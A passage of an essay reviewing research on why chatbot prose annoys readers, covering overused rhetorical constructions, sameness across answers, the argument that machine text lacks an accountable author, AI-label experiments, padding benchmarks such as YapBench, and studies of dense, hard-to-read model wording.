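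Five commercial models used the construction between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts. Of the 307 uses the researchers classified, only four were defective (false, confusing or unfair to someone's position), but 52.8 percent were optional, meaning correct but unneeded. A third of the 33 human uses were optional. If those shares held across all the answers, unneeded corrections would be roughly four to fifteen times as common in the models' Chinese as in people's. That estimate is rough because the human texts answered different prompts, the sample of human uses was small, and Claude did the first round of labelling.

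This result supports roon in that almost none of the sentences is wrong. But an unneeded correction also fits the definition of padding, even for someone reading a chatbot's prose for the first time.

The overuse also does not appear in every genre. Boggia counted the English forms in texts by three Claude models across several genres. In oratory, the models produced 33.5 per 10,000 words, against 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, the kind of writing most people want from a chatbot, they produced 1.3, against 8.2 for people on the Stack Exchange forums. Argument, journalism and encyclopedic prose showed no significant difference. The models' figure for answers represents about one occurrence in 21 passages of a few hundred words each, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. The human speeches also included some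 by Lincoln and Jefferson, whose style differs from that of modern speechwriters. The results tentatively suggest that no single multiplier describes how much chatbots overuse a device.

Boggia concludes that a model should use the figure as often as human writers do in each genre, rather than try to eliminate it. That seems better than a ban, which would also remove the useful remark about the disk. But a model could match the human rate exactly and still put every correction in the wrong place.

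Zamaraeva and colleagues come closest to testing whether familiarity explains the annoyance. "Rather than" appeared about seven times as often in the 2026 papers they collected as in papers from 2019. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5 percent of the ordinary 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3 percent of the ordinary 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses.

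Over-exposure to the phrase alone would have made the old uses grate too, because by 2026 both readers had seen it everywhere. The annoying uses differed mostly in praising one option and running down the other, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Many rejected a position that nobody would defend. Still, both readers expected the newer papers to annoy them, and a few sentences of context can reveal a paper's date. They may also have learned through exposure to dislike this particular use of the phrase, in which case roon and the critics are both partly right.

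The two readers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. They objected to 91 and 66 of the 1,000, and only 19 were the same. Yet most 2026 papers annoyed at least one of them somewhere, because small chances add up. If each use annoys a reader with probability p, independently of the others, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For the more easily annoyed reader, p was about 0.115, so a paper with one use would annoy that reader 11.5 percent of the time. A paper with eight uses, the average for 2026, would do so about 62 percent of the time, even if its sentences were no worse.

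### Sameness across answers

The same reasoning applies to everything a person reads, not only to one paper. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared eight million words of machine text with eight million words of human text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text. At the machine rate of about once every 2,900 words, roughly one 300-word answer in ten would contain the phrase, and a reader would have no reason to object to it in a single answer.

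Massaro also divided the number of different four-word sequences by the total number. The result was 0.69 for the machine text and 0.89 for the human text, so the models reused their phrases more. Part of the difference could come from generating the machine texts by giving a number of prompts to various models, since texts on the same subject share phrases whoever writes them. Massaro argues that fewer different phrases mean fewer ideas. That inference is weak, because a phrase like "one of the most" isn't an idea, and a writer can express a new idea entirely in stock phrases.

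In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues treated each story's features as a position in space and found that the average positions of the five models were closer to one another than any of them was to the human average. Human stories were also more spread out, lying 22 percent further from their own centre than machine stories did from theirs. The human story was the most unusual of the six versions in 58 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. The 58 percent figure probably overstates the difference, because it is based on how far a story lies from its nearest neighbours, and five-sixths of the possible neighbours are machine stories. The shared prompts may also have made the models' stories more alike. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) explores this possibility by examining which features a prompt already bears on. The difference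 in spread is harder to attribute to these effects.

The models don't all write alike. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models formed six distinct clusters, and that some models had a wider range than others. But six voices are very few. A linguist writing in Scientific American compared essays by ChatGPT with essays by people and noticed that the ChatGPT essays shared a single voice. Each person has an idiolect, an individual way of using language, so a hundred essays by a hundred people contain a hundred idiolects.

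People's own writing may be becoming less varied too. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that variation in the linguistic complexity of online texts fell sharply after ChatGPT's launch, then declined further as use grew. Other changes online in those years may have contributed, but the study found the same loss of variety when it had models polish human texts.

Sameness does no harm when a question has one right answer. Everyone who asks how to count the lines in a file should get `wc -l`. Sameness matters when someone has to compare texts. If 200 job applicants each ask a chatbot for a cover letter, every letter may be clear, polite and accurate, and any one of them might have impressed an employer who saw it alone. But an employer who reads all 200 learns very little about whom to interview. A similar problem arises when someone dislikes a chatbot's plan for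 a difficult conversation, asks for another, and gets the same plan in new words.

Omissions add up in the same way. If one adviser never thinks of a useful option, a few clients lose out, and other advisers will mention it. But far fewer people will ever hear of the option if millions of answers to the same question leave it out.

This is a defect in the whole set of answers, so an editor couldn't mark it on a page, and even fair tests in which readers choose the better of two answers can't detect it. A human writer with equally fixed habits does no comparable damage, because there are so many other writers. But a few models answer an enormous number of questions, so even if roon is right that the prose is only over-familiar, that is still a fault in the service.

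### What a test of exposure would need

Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge that whether annoyance grows with exposure is still an open question. One of their two readers felt they were becoming more irritable as the labelling went on, but that reader's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat. Exposure could also reduce annoyance. Psychologists have often found that people come to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, and Yuntian Deng observed that "Claudish" gets easier to read with practice.

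A proper experiment would recruit people who have hardly used chatbots, though they are getting harder to find, and randomly assign them to three groups for several weeks. The first group would read answers to everyday questions in a single model's house style. The second would read the same facts, at the same length, in many different styles. The third would read equally repetitive answers by one competent human, so that the experiment could separate dislike of chatbot prose from boredom with any one voice.

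Everyone would rate a fresh set of answers at the start and again at the end, without knowing who wrote them. Some should be older human texts that happen to share the devices, to see whether Gwern's trouble with Pratchett is common. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest a smaller, similar test that varies how many uses of a phrase people read before the ones that count toward the results.

Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because a reader can tire of a style that still works. The participants should also be timed as they find a fact or carry out an instruction from each answer. If roon is right, the first group will like the house style less by the end but will do these tasks as well as they did at the start. If a group struggles to find the facts on the first day, familiarity can't be the cause.

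## The case that what is missing is an author

Suppose a colleague emails three clear paragraphs on why the company should change its backup system. The reader finds them convincing, then learns that the colleague typed one line into a chatbot and pasted in the result without reading it closely. The reader now has less reason to rely on the paragraphs, even though the wording is the same. This is the third objection to machine-written prose, and improving the sentences wouldn't answer it.

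Eve Fairbanks observes that people tend to get stuck in their writing when an idea is wrong. Clear prose used to be fairly good evidence, then, that somebody had done the thinking. A chatbot can write equally clear prose about a vague idea and add sources and caveats on request, so readers can no longer assume that anyone weighed them.

Readers make such inferences anyway. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers collected 10,008 paragraphs and had about ten people rate each one, without mentioning AI. The 29 ratings covered the writing and the writer's personality, emotions and political opinions. AI help distorted what readers concluded about the writers and their views. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a related risk. If a model adds material while polishing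 a post, readers can't tell where the addition came from, so the post can seem more credible even though nobody has verified anything.

### Writing as testimony

The fullest version of the argument is *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a LessWrong post by TsviBT. It starts with the obvious objection that if two people publish identical texts, what either of them was thinking shouldn't matter, because the reader gets the same words.

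TsviBT answers that readers treat a text as an assertion. They assume that the writer believes it for good reason, thinks it relevant and will answer questions about it. The writer stakes some reputation on it, so people learn whom to trust on subjects such as mathematics or photography. A machine-written sentence, by contrast, is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

In one of the post's examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one witness instead of two, and he can find that out by asking them. The same thing can happen when two colleagues recommend a supplier whose name they both got from the same chatbot, but if they present the recommendation as their own opinion, nobody will think to ask where it came from.

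TsviBT also presents people who post machine text with a dilemma. If the text contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they can write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second step is the weak one, because a scientist who reads English well but writes it badly may be able to check every sentence of a machine-written explanation and still be unable to write a better one. TsviBT would rather have the scientist's clumsy version, because a reader can sometimes work out what a struggling writer meant, though a journal editor might disagree.

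The argument doesn't depend on whether language models think. TsviBT points out that even if they do, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. A commenter adds that nearly the same objection would apply to a human ghostwriter hired to expand a rough draft, though ghostwriters cost too much for this to have been a common problem.

The ghostwriter comparison also suggests a remedy. A politician who goes through a speechwriter's draft, cuts what she doesn't believe and delivers the rest has made its claims her own, and voters can hold her to them. Someone who checks a chatbot's draft with the same care can answer for it too. TsviBT partly accepts this, conceding that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text.

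### Who did the work

The computer company Oxide makes a related argument about effort in its guidance to employees, which *Using LLMs at Oxide* (Willison, 2025) credits to Bryan Cantrill. Writing normally takes more work than reading, so a reader who gets stuck on a difficult passage can assume that the writer understands it and that persisting is worthwhile. If the text was generated, the sender may not have read it, and the passage may be difficult because it makes no sense.

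Johanna Larsson goes further in *The social contract of writing*, arguing that using a model breaks the contract even when the content is correct, well researched and decently written, because the writer has put in less effort than the reader expected. Larsson spent much of a day writing the piece while watching old movies on television.

Oxide's version is more convincing because it treats effort as a sign of understanding. An expert can take two minutes to correctly answer a question that a student spends a week getting wrong, and nobody feels cheated by the expert. Larsson's version fits personal writing better. A letter of condolence is partly a gift of the writer's time, and a quick one from a chatbot lacks that even if the wording is perfect.

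Oxide's rules vary with what the reader expects. Employees must never use a model to write chat messages, emails or review comments. They may use one for what the company calls operational writing, such as system documentation, where the reader expects "correctness, not authorship". Even then, a person must verify the result and remain accountable for it. Oxide doesn't think disclosure always solves the problem, because saying that a model wrote something can be a way of disowning it.

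Oxide's rule for public writing is its strictest. A person must write the text, and a detection program called Pangram should classify it as entirely human before publication. The check protects the company from suspicion but gives readers no further evidence of thought. It could also force a writer schooled in Kenya, as Marcus Olang was, to rework their own sentences because they resemble a model's, though Oxide considers such false alarms very unlikely.

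### Readers who only want the idea

If a model can explain an idea better than the person who had it, a reader who wants the idea should prefer the model's explanation. For some texts this is clearly right. A commenter on TsviBT's post imagines a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. If anyone could easily verify that this number never reaches 1, it would be just as valuable if a model had found it. The commenter contrasts this with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if a model had made them up, even if no reader could tell.

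Most explanations fall somewhere between these two. A reader can check each step in an explanation of long division, but has to take much of a summary of seventeenth-century Spanish history on trust. The improved explanation must also still express the same idea. When asked only to correct a student's grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the reason the student gave, and an author who struggles to express an idea may not notice such a change.

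When the author does check, the reader gains from the model's help, and meeting TsviBT's demand to "Just give me the prompt" would often leave the reader worse off. Another commenter observes that the text may have come from a long exchange that nobody could reproduce from the prompt alone.

A similar dispute concerns literature. The writer Ted Chiang has argued that literature is communication between an author and a reader, which a language model cannot provide. *LLMs and Literature*, an essay written partly in reply, counts writing as good if it makes people think or feel, and points out that a sunset over a lake can move someone even though nobody intended anything by it. This is a good reply to the claim that all literary value needs a human author, but it doesn't help with the veterans' accounts, because readers rely on those to find out what happened.

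### The same text under two labels

Researchers can separate dislike of the source from dislike of the prose by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this on the largest scale in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 16 experiments on 27,491 people. Participants read poems or stories by ChatGPT. In most of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text and told others that it was by "a participant in a prior study". According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent.

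The study's *Online Appendix* describes attempts to remove the penalty by having people read about AI's emotional abilities, asking them to judge coherence instead of artistry, and presenting the AI as a human writer's tool. None of these reliably helped, and in one experiment the penalty grew when the researchers gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture.

The appendix also gives some support to the effort argument. People who saw the AI label thought less effort had gone into the text. In several experiments, the penalty disappeared or reversed once the researchers adjusted for perceived effort. But participants judged the effort after reading, so some may have disliked the text first and therefore concluded that it took little work.

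Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They had 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled as written by a human, as written by an AI, or not at all. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. That gap of about 4 percent is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, and it is compatible with the larger study's 6.2 percent. The stories with no label scored lowest, at 4.37, which is hard to explain if the AI label is what lowers ratings. The labels had a much clearer effect on how long people thought the writing had taken, with typical estimates of 148 minutes under the human label and 6 under the AI label.

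None of these texts was by a person, so the experiments can't compare the effect of the label with that of the prose. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg varied both in *Bot or not*. They used human and AI stories, and told half the readers of each kind that a person had written them. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives the published results for 1,682 people. Readers rated the AI stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, while believing that a person had written a story added about 3 percent. If the two effects simply add up, correctly labelled AI stories would still have scored slightly higher for quality, on average, than correctly labelled human ones.

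There is less evidence on explanatory prose. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labelling an informational article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults, but had limited other effects. For *AI-generated arguments are persuasive, even when labeled* (2026), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was equally persuasive with an AI label, a human expert label or no label, even though 92 percent of those who saw a label believed it.

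What people say about a label may not match what they do. In an experiment by Abel and Johnson, described in Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), readers who knew that a story was by an AI found it less authentic and evocative. Forty percent said they would pay less for AI work. But halfway through the story, those who knew its source offered as much of their own study payment to read the rest as those who didn't. The reaction could still be stronger in ordinary life, where nobody pays people to start reading and they can stop at the first suspicious sentence.

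Researchers often call the label effect a bias, but that assumes the source shouldn't matter. If TsviBT is right, learning that nobody stands behind a claim is a good reason to trust it less. It is harder to defend as a reason to rate the writing lower, because the words haven't changed. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), human judges favoured texts labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points and AI judges favoured them by 34.3 points. The same features could count for a text under one label and against it under the other. A wish to know the author presumably doesn't explain the AI judges' preference. They may have picked up the idea that machine writing is inferior, and so may some of the human judges.

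The experiments also barely test the testimony argument. The supposed human author was usually an anonymous study participant or, in Todasco and Cesare's study, an invented writer called J. Taylor. Readers couldn't question these people or hold them accountable. A better test would give employees the same memo from a named colleague and tell some that the colleague wrote it, others that the colleague checked and approved a model's draft, and the rest that the colleague pasted in a model's draft without reading it. If accountability is what readers want, the first two groups should trust the memo about equally.

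Research on mixed settings comes a little closer. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that trust in AI-written text falls where readers believe that some of the content comes from machines and some from people. That fits the idea that clear prose has become weaker evidence of thought, since any given text might have no author.

### Answers that someone asked for

Someone who asks a chatbot how to count the lines in a file knows that no person wrote the answer. They aren't misled about how much effort went into it, and they can run the command to see whether it works. TsviBT objects to sharing or reading machine text as though someone wrote it, and this person is doing neither. Oxide, which bans generated emails, encourages employees to use models for research as long as they check what they find. But if the person pastes the same answer into an email as their own advice, TsviBT's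 objection fully applies.

Parts of the testimony argument still matter when someone has asked for the answer. The user can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but the replies may not explain how it reached its answer, as Eve Fairbanks found when she asked ChatGPT about its raccoon. TsviBT also complains that models seldom admit ignorance, and describes getting false or outdated summaries when asking about reproductive biology. These faults are serious, but they concern accuracy, and a human author could have made the same mistakes. The person who asked mainly needs to know whether the answer is right and how much they have to read to use it.

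## Padding and over-compression in chatbot answers

Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact or a command has to read or scan the whole answer to find it. This extra reading is fairly easy to measure for very simple requests, and Borisov and colleagues measured it with YapBench, a test published in January 2026. Of its 304 prompts, 60 give the model almost no information, such as a row of smiley faces, the number 42 or the word "help". The best reply to these is a brief request for clarification. Another 126 prompts are questions with one short factual answer, and the remaining 118 ask for a single command or line of code.

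The score for each prompt compares the model's answer with the minimal sufficient one:

max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of the model's answer in characters and B is the length of the minimal one. For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. If a model replies "George Orwell wrote 1984, which came out in 1949.", it has used 49 characters and scores 49 − 13 = 36. An answer shorter than the minimal one scores zero.

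Borisov and colleagues scored each model by averaging its median scores on the three kinds of prompt. The median is the middle score, so a few very long answers can't dominate the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo had medians of 18 on the unclear prompts, 36 on the facts and 14 on the commands, for an average of about 23, the lowest of the 76 models. GPT-5.2 came ninth with about 87, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came last with 1,427, or roughly 240 unneeded words.

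About nine-tenths of the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 comes from the unclear prompts, which makes it weaker evidence that newer models pad more in general. On commands the two models differ by only seven characters. GPT-5.2's reply to the prompt "42" gave the number's meaning in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the answer to life, the universe and everything, and then a question about what the person wanted. Gemini 3 Flash's reply to the same prompt also covered the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson's shirt number.

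Other models also did well on one kind of prompt and badly on another. GPT-5 had the lowest median on factual questions, 8.5 characters, but a median of 272.5 on unclear prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's medians were 63 on facts and 616 on commands. Models often answered requests for a command with a small tutorial. When asked for the Git command that shows the state of a project's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave `git status`, then explained the output, invented a sample of it and listed shorter variants. A developer learning Git might want all of this, but the command alone would have answered the prompt.

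Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to score slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in scores. With so few models, a correlation that size would appear more than one time in ten even if there were no trend. Among Z.ai's models, scores fell from 1,427 for GLM-4.5 to 931 for GLM-4.6 and 66 for GLM-4.7. Letting a model reason before answering had no consistent effect either. It roughly halved DeepSeek-v3.2's score and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

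Other figures seem to show much faster growth. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for models that answer directly, and about 5 a year for models that reason first. These figures are compatible with YapBench's weak trend. Those benchmark questions often need a lot of working, while YapBench uses easy questions and counts only the final answer that the user sees. A model's working could grow tenfold without making that answer any longer.

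YapBench doesn't score correctness. "Aldous Huxley" has 13 characters, the same as "George Orwell", so a model that named Huxley as the author of *1984* would get a perfect score of zero. Borisov and colleagues left correctness out on purpose, because almost any current chatbot can answer these questions. That is reasonable for a question as easy as the Orwell one, but it means that a low score isn't evidence of a good assistant. They also chose prompts that call for short answers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model writes too much when it explains a mortgage, where more detail may help. They plan to add such tasks as a control.

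Some of the excess is useful even on these prompts. When asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named the Antarctic and explained that scientists define deserts by how little rain or snow they get. Without the explanation, a reader expecting the Sahara might think the answer was wrong. YapBench counts both the explanation and the list of the three largest deserts that followed as excess.

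The published scores stop at the end of 2025, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, though Borisov and colleagues keep a live leaderboard for newer models. The scores also come from models run without the instructions companies add to their own apps, so the same model may write more or less in those apps.

### Do models write more when they are unsure?

A model might pad an answer because it is uncertain of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to people's hesitation when they are uncertain. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were one to three tokens long, told the models to be as concise as possible and use a single phrase if they could, and counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose answers 29 percent of the time on average across five sets of questions, and 50 percent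 of the time on the set about books and film scripts.

The verbose answers were also worse. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. This should have favoured long answers, which have more chances to include the right words, but the concise answers scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale, on average across all models and question sets. On questions about research papers, the concise answers averaged 63 and the verbose ones 42.

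One of these questions was about the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, and a model answered, "It is very large". Another was about what costumes some teenagers had to wear, and a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. The first answer avoids giving a number, while the second lists several guesses to raise the chance that one is right.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models were less certain when their answers were longer. They suggest that when a model is confident, an informative token, such as the start of the right number, is much more probable than the others. When the model is uncertain, the probabilities are more even, and it may produce a safe, uninformative opening, such as a repetition of the question, which it then has to continue to complete the sentence.

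This is plausible, but few people would complain about the length of a four-word answer like "It is very large." Difficult questions could also make a model both less certain and wordier, without the uncertainty causing the extra words. Uncertainty can't explain much of the padding that Borisov and colleagues found, because models can easily answer questions like which planet is largest.

Later studies found no general link between length and doubt. *KAIO* (2025), which tested models on difficult Korean questions, found no detectable difference in length between most models' right and wrong answers. GPT-5 wrote more when it was right, averaging 8,807 tokens against 5,532 when it was wrong.

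In competition mathematics, the length of an answer can be a strong sign of whether it is right, because harder problems need longer solutions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested how well length separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.965. On a different benchmark, the score fell for all eight models, by between 0.08 and 0.22. So a person who gets a long answer to a question about their lease can't conclude from its length that the answer is a guess.

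### Constructions that slow readers down

People who work with coding agents often have the opposite problem, with reports so dense that they have to read them twice. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for the cause in grammar and word choice. For decades, psychologists of language have timed readers and tracked their eyes to learn which constructions slow them down. Clark and colleagues counted several of these constructions in text by recent models. The examples below are from their study, with a plainer version of each.

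| Construction | What a model wrote | A plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Clause with "that" left out | "the papercut people feel day-to-day" | the small annoyance that people notice every day |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "is_file() swallows that and returns False" | is_file() returns False without reporting the error |
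| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that makes soundtracks for horror films |
| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | A cat is much calmer if it can always get up and away |
| Unusual word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Every behavioural test failed on the original code, as it should |

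These constructions are hard to read for different reasons. In the sentence about the cat, the reader has to remember "cat" through seven more words before reaching its verb, "is". "Calendar" is nearly always a noun, so the reader has to reinterpret it as a verb. Stacked nouns can leave it unclear which words belong together. Clark and colleagues cite the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", in which the squad may be helping either the victim or the dog.

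The study compared 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were smaller models from the Llama and Olmo families, whose developers release them at different stages of training. Most models held conversations on ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40. The nine larger ones also looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed what they found. All 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the human in the conversations and coding sessions, so some of the models' style may be a response to machine-written messages.

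All nine larger models used more rare word pairs than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. Most also put more distance between related words and strung more nouns together. In conversation, most left out "that" more often.

The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. For rare word pairs, inanimate subjects and nouns used as verbs, the only human texts were essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 that had earned one of the top two marks. A professional columnist would probably also use more unusual word pairs than a good 13-year-old student. For the other constructions, the researchers compared conversations with film and television subtitles, and coding reports with Stack Exchange posts. Film characters rarely explain why a test failed, and a forum post differs somewhat from a report on finished work.

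In their other comparison, Clark and colleagues kept the subject matter the same by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should change the wording but keep most of the meaning. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it in your calendar", the model could have used the ordinary phrase but didn't. For nearly all the larger models, the original text had more rare word pairs than the translated version. For most of them, it also had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects and more clauses without "that". It had fewer clauses with "that", which suggests that these models tend to omit the word when it is optional.

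One objection is that translation programs favour common wording, so a round trip would remove unusual phrases from almost any text, including a good novelist's. The researchers cite earlier work that found this. But the round trip barely changed the rarity of the word pairs in text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model, so the translator can't account for the whole difference. A round trip of the student essays would have been a useful check. The results also weren't uniform, since in the essays the gaps between related words stayed the same or grew slightly after translation.

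Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures in three settings. In eight of them, the margins of error didn't overlap. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, takes the improvement to mean that readability is a training choice. The result shows that a frontier model can use fewer of these constructions than the one before it, but not what Anthropic changed or whether it was aiming for readability.

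### Counting constructions is not timing readers

Clark and colleagues inferred the difficulty of this text from earlier research on its constructions. They didn't time anyone reading it or ask anyone what it meant, and a construction that is hard in one sentence can be easy in another. One of their examples of a clause without "that" is an essay line by Opus 5, "the cell phone policy you are considering", which few English speakers would stumble over. "Calendar it" is unusual, but most people would probably understand it at once.

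Counts of constructions can also miss what confuses a reader. Claude's line about a hung study that might "wedge the deep-link" has stacked nouns and an odd verb, but even with every phrase spelled out, it would still confuse someone who doesn't know what a deep link is. Yuntian Deng, who built a translator for this style, told the University of Waterloo that many of the odd expressions are established terms from different technical fields. Each term may be precise, but Claude can draw on more of these fields than any one person could, so few readers know all the terms.

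Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, came closer to measuring reading time. They trained a program on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long a reader would spend on each word. Then they asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 news articles without changing the facts, and compared the predicted reading times for the originals and the rewrites.

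The rewrites averaged 496 words and the originals 511. Predicted reading time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds, an average increase of 1.6 percent. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, though each was easier to guess from the ones before it. Time per word tended to increase more in articles that the model shortened more. But the predicted total still fell slightly, from 117.1 seconds to 115.6.

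The predicted increase was only 3.5 milliseconds per word, while the program's predictions were typically off by about 15 or 16. Averaging over hundreds of articles cancels out random errors, so a small difference can still be real. But it wouldn't cancel an error specific to machine-written text, and the program had learned only from people reading human writing. The study gives some support to the idea that shorter text takes more effort per word, though the predicted effect is small. The effect could be larger for a coding agent's report, which is much harder to follow than a news rewrite.

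### Training a model to save words

Clark and colleagues suspect that companies have made their models' prose denser by training the models on goals other than communication. To test whether this could happen, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn descriptions of events into English sentences. One description listed "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the thing and "the kids" as the recipients. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the second is one word longer.

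The reward for each sentence was

correctness × format − λ × length.

Correctness and format were each 1 or 0, length was the number of tokens, and λ (lambda) was the penalty per token. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each word and the full stop count as one token. The shorter sentence has seven tokens and scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, while the longer one has eight and scores 0.2.

For each description, the model wrote 16 sentences, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. If all 16 were correct, their rewards differed only because of length. The researchers never told the model to write densely or pointed out that it could choose its wording.

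Across repeated training runs with no length penalty, the share of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Adding any penalty made every run choose the shorter version almost every time. For the two kinds of sentence in which "that" is optional, such as "knew (that) the answer was wrong", the model chose the short form more than 98 percent of the time.

People drop "that" less consistently, and are more likely to include it when the next words are hard to predict, which helps the reader. Someone who reads "She knew the answer" may take it as a complete sentence, then have to reinterpret it when "was wrong" follows. Putting "that" after "knew" prevents the misreading, but the length penalty counted it only as an extra token.

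These figures come from training that let the model drift as far as it liked from its original behaviour. Companies often add a second penalty to limit such drift, and Clark and colleagues tested one too. If β (beta) is the strength of that penalty and Δ is the number of tokens saved, training that ran to its ideal end point would give

log(odds of short wording, after) = log(odds of short wording, before) + λΔ / β.

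The highest length penalty tested was λ = 0.1, with β = 0.04. At those values, saving one token would add 2.5 to the log odds of choosing the shorter version, which multiplies the odds by about 12. A model that initially chose each version half the time would then choose the shorter one about 92 percent of the time. At the lowest penalty, 0.01, it would do so only 56 percent of the time. In the experiment, the preference for short wording also grew more gradually when the drift penalty was in place.

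The habit carried over to some wordings that the model hadn't practised. The model also dropped "that" from "was sure that the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so that we could follow along". The habit mostly didn't carry over to less similar choices. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only without the drift penalty. Its choices between active and passive sentences, and between "to" and "in order to", showed no such shift. It already nearly always wrote "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies", so it had little room to change.

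The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model drop small words that help readers, but not that it produces the rest of the dense style. The model had to copy every phrase from the description and keep the given verb, so it couldn't write "calendar it" or string together nouns of its own.

### Why the researchers suspect RLVR

Clark and colleagues think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a more likely source of the density than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people tend to prefer longer answers, which should push a model away from compression. In RLVR, no human reader scores the answers. Models can also work with only a limited amount of text at once, so saying more with fewer tokens may be an advantage.

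The Olmo models fit this account. All three have 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Compared with round-trip translations, the excess of rare word pairs grew from the base model to the version that follows instructions, and grew again in Olmo Think, the version trained to reason. Olmo Think's results were as pronounced as the frontier models'. But it differs from the other versions in more than one way, and a software fault gave it different opening instructions from the rest.

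The argument is weakest in assuming that training puts pressure on models to be brief. A model can earn the RLVR reward with pages of working, so the reward doesn't favour short wording unless the company adds a length penalty or the model keeps reaching its length limit. Clark and colleagues used a length penalty in their own experiment, but they don't know which penalties the frontier companies use. They describe the link to RLVR as speculation and say that identifying the cause would ideally mean studying frontier models during training.

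Reasoning training also doesn't seem to make answers short overall. Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, a larger relative of Olmo Think, averaged about 530 excess characters on YapBench, more than most of the models there. If it also writes like its smaller relative, it uses too many words for easy questions and its wording is harder to read. A preference for short text wouldn't by itself produce both problems. Training may favour shorter wording within a sentence but do little to limit how many sentences the model adds.

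### How much is enough

Explanations may work best at medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 people 15 reasoning problems, each with an explanation and a verdict by GPT-5, and asked whether GPT-5 was right. In seven cases the researchers had changed the verdict to a wrong one but left the reasoning as it was. People had an estimated 54 percent chance of catching the error with a medium-length explanation, 25 percent with a short one and 31 percent with a long one.

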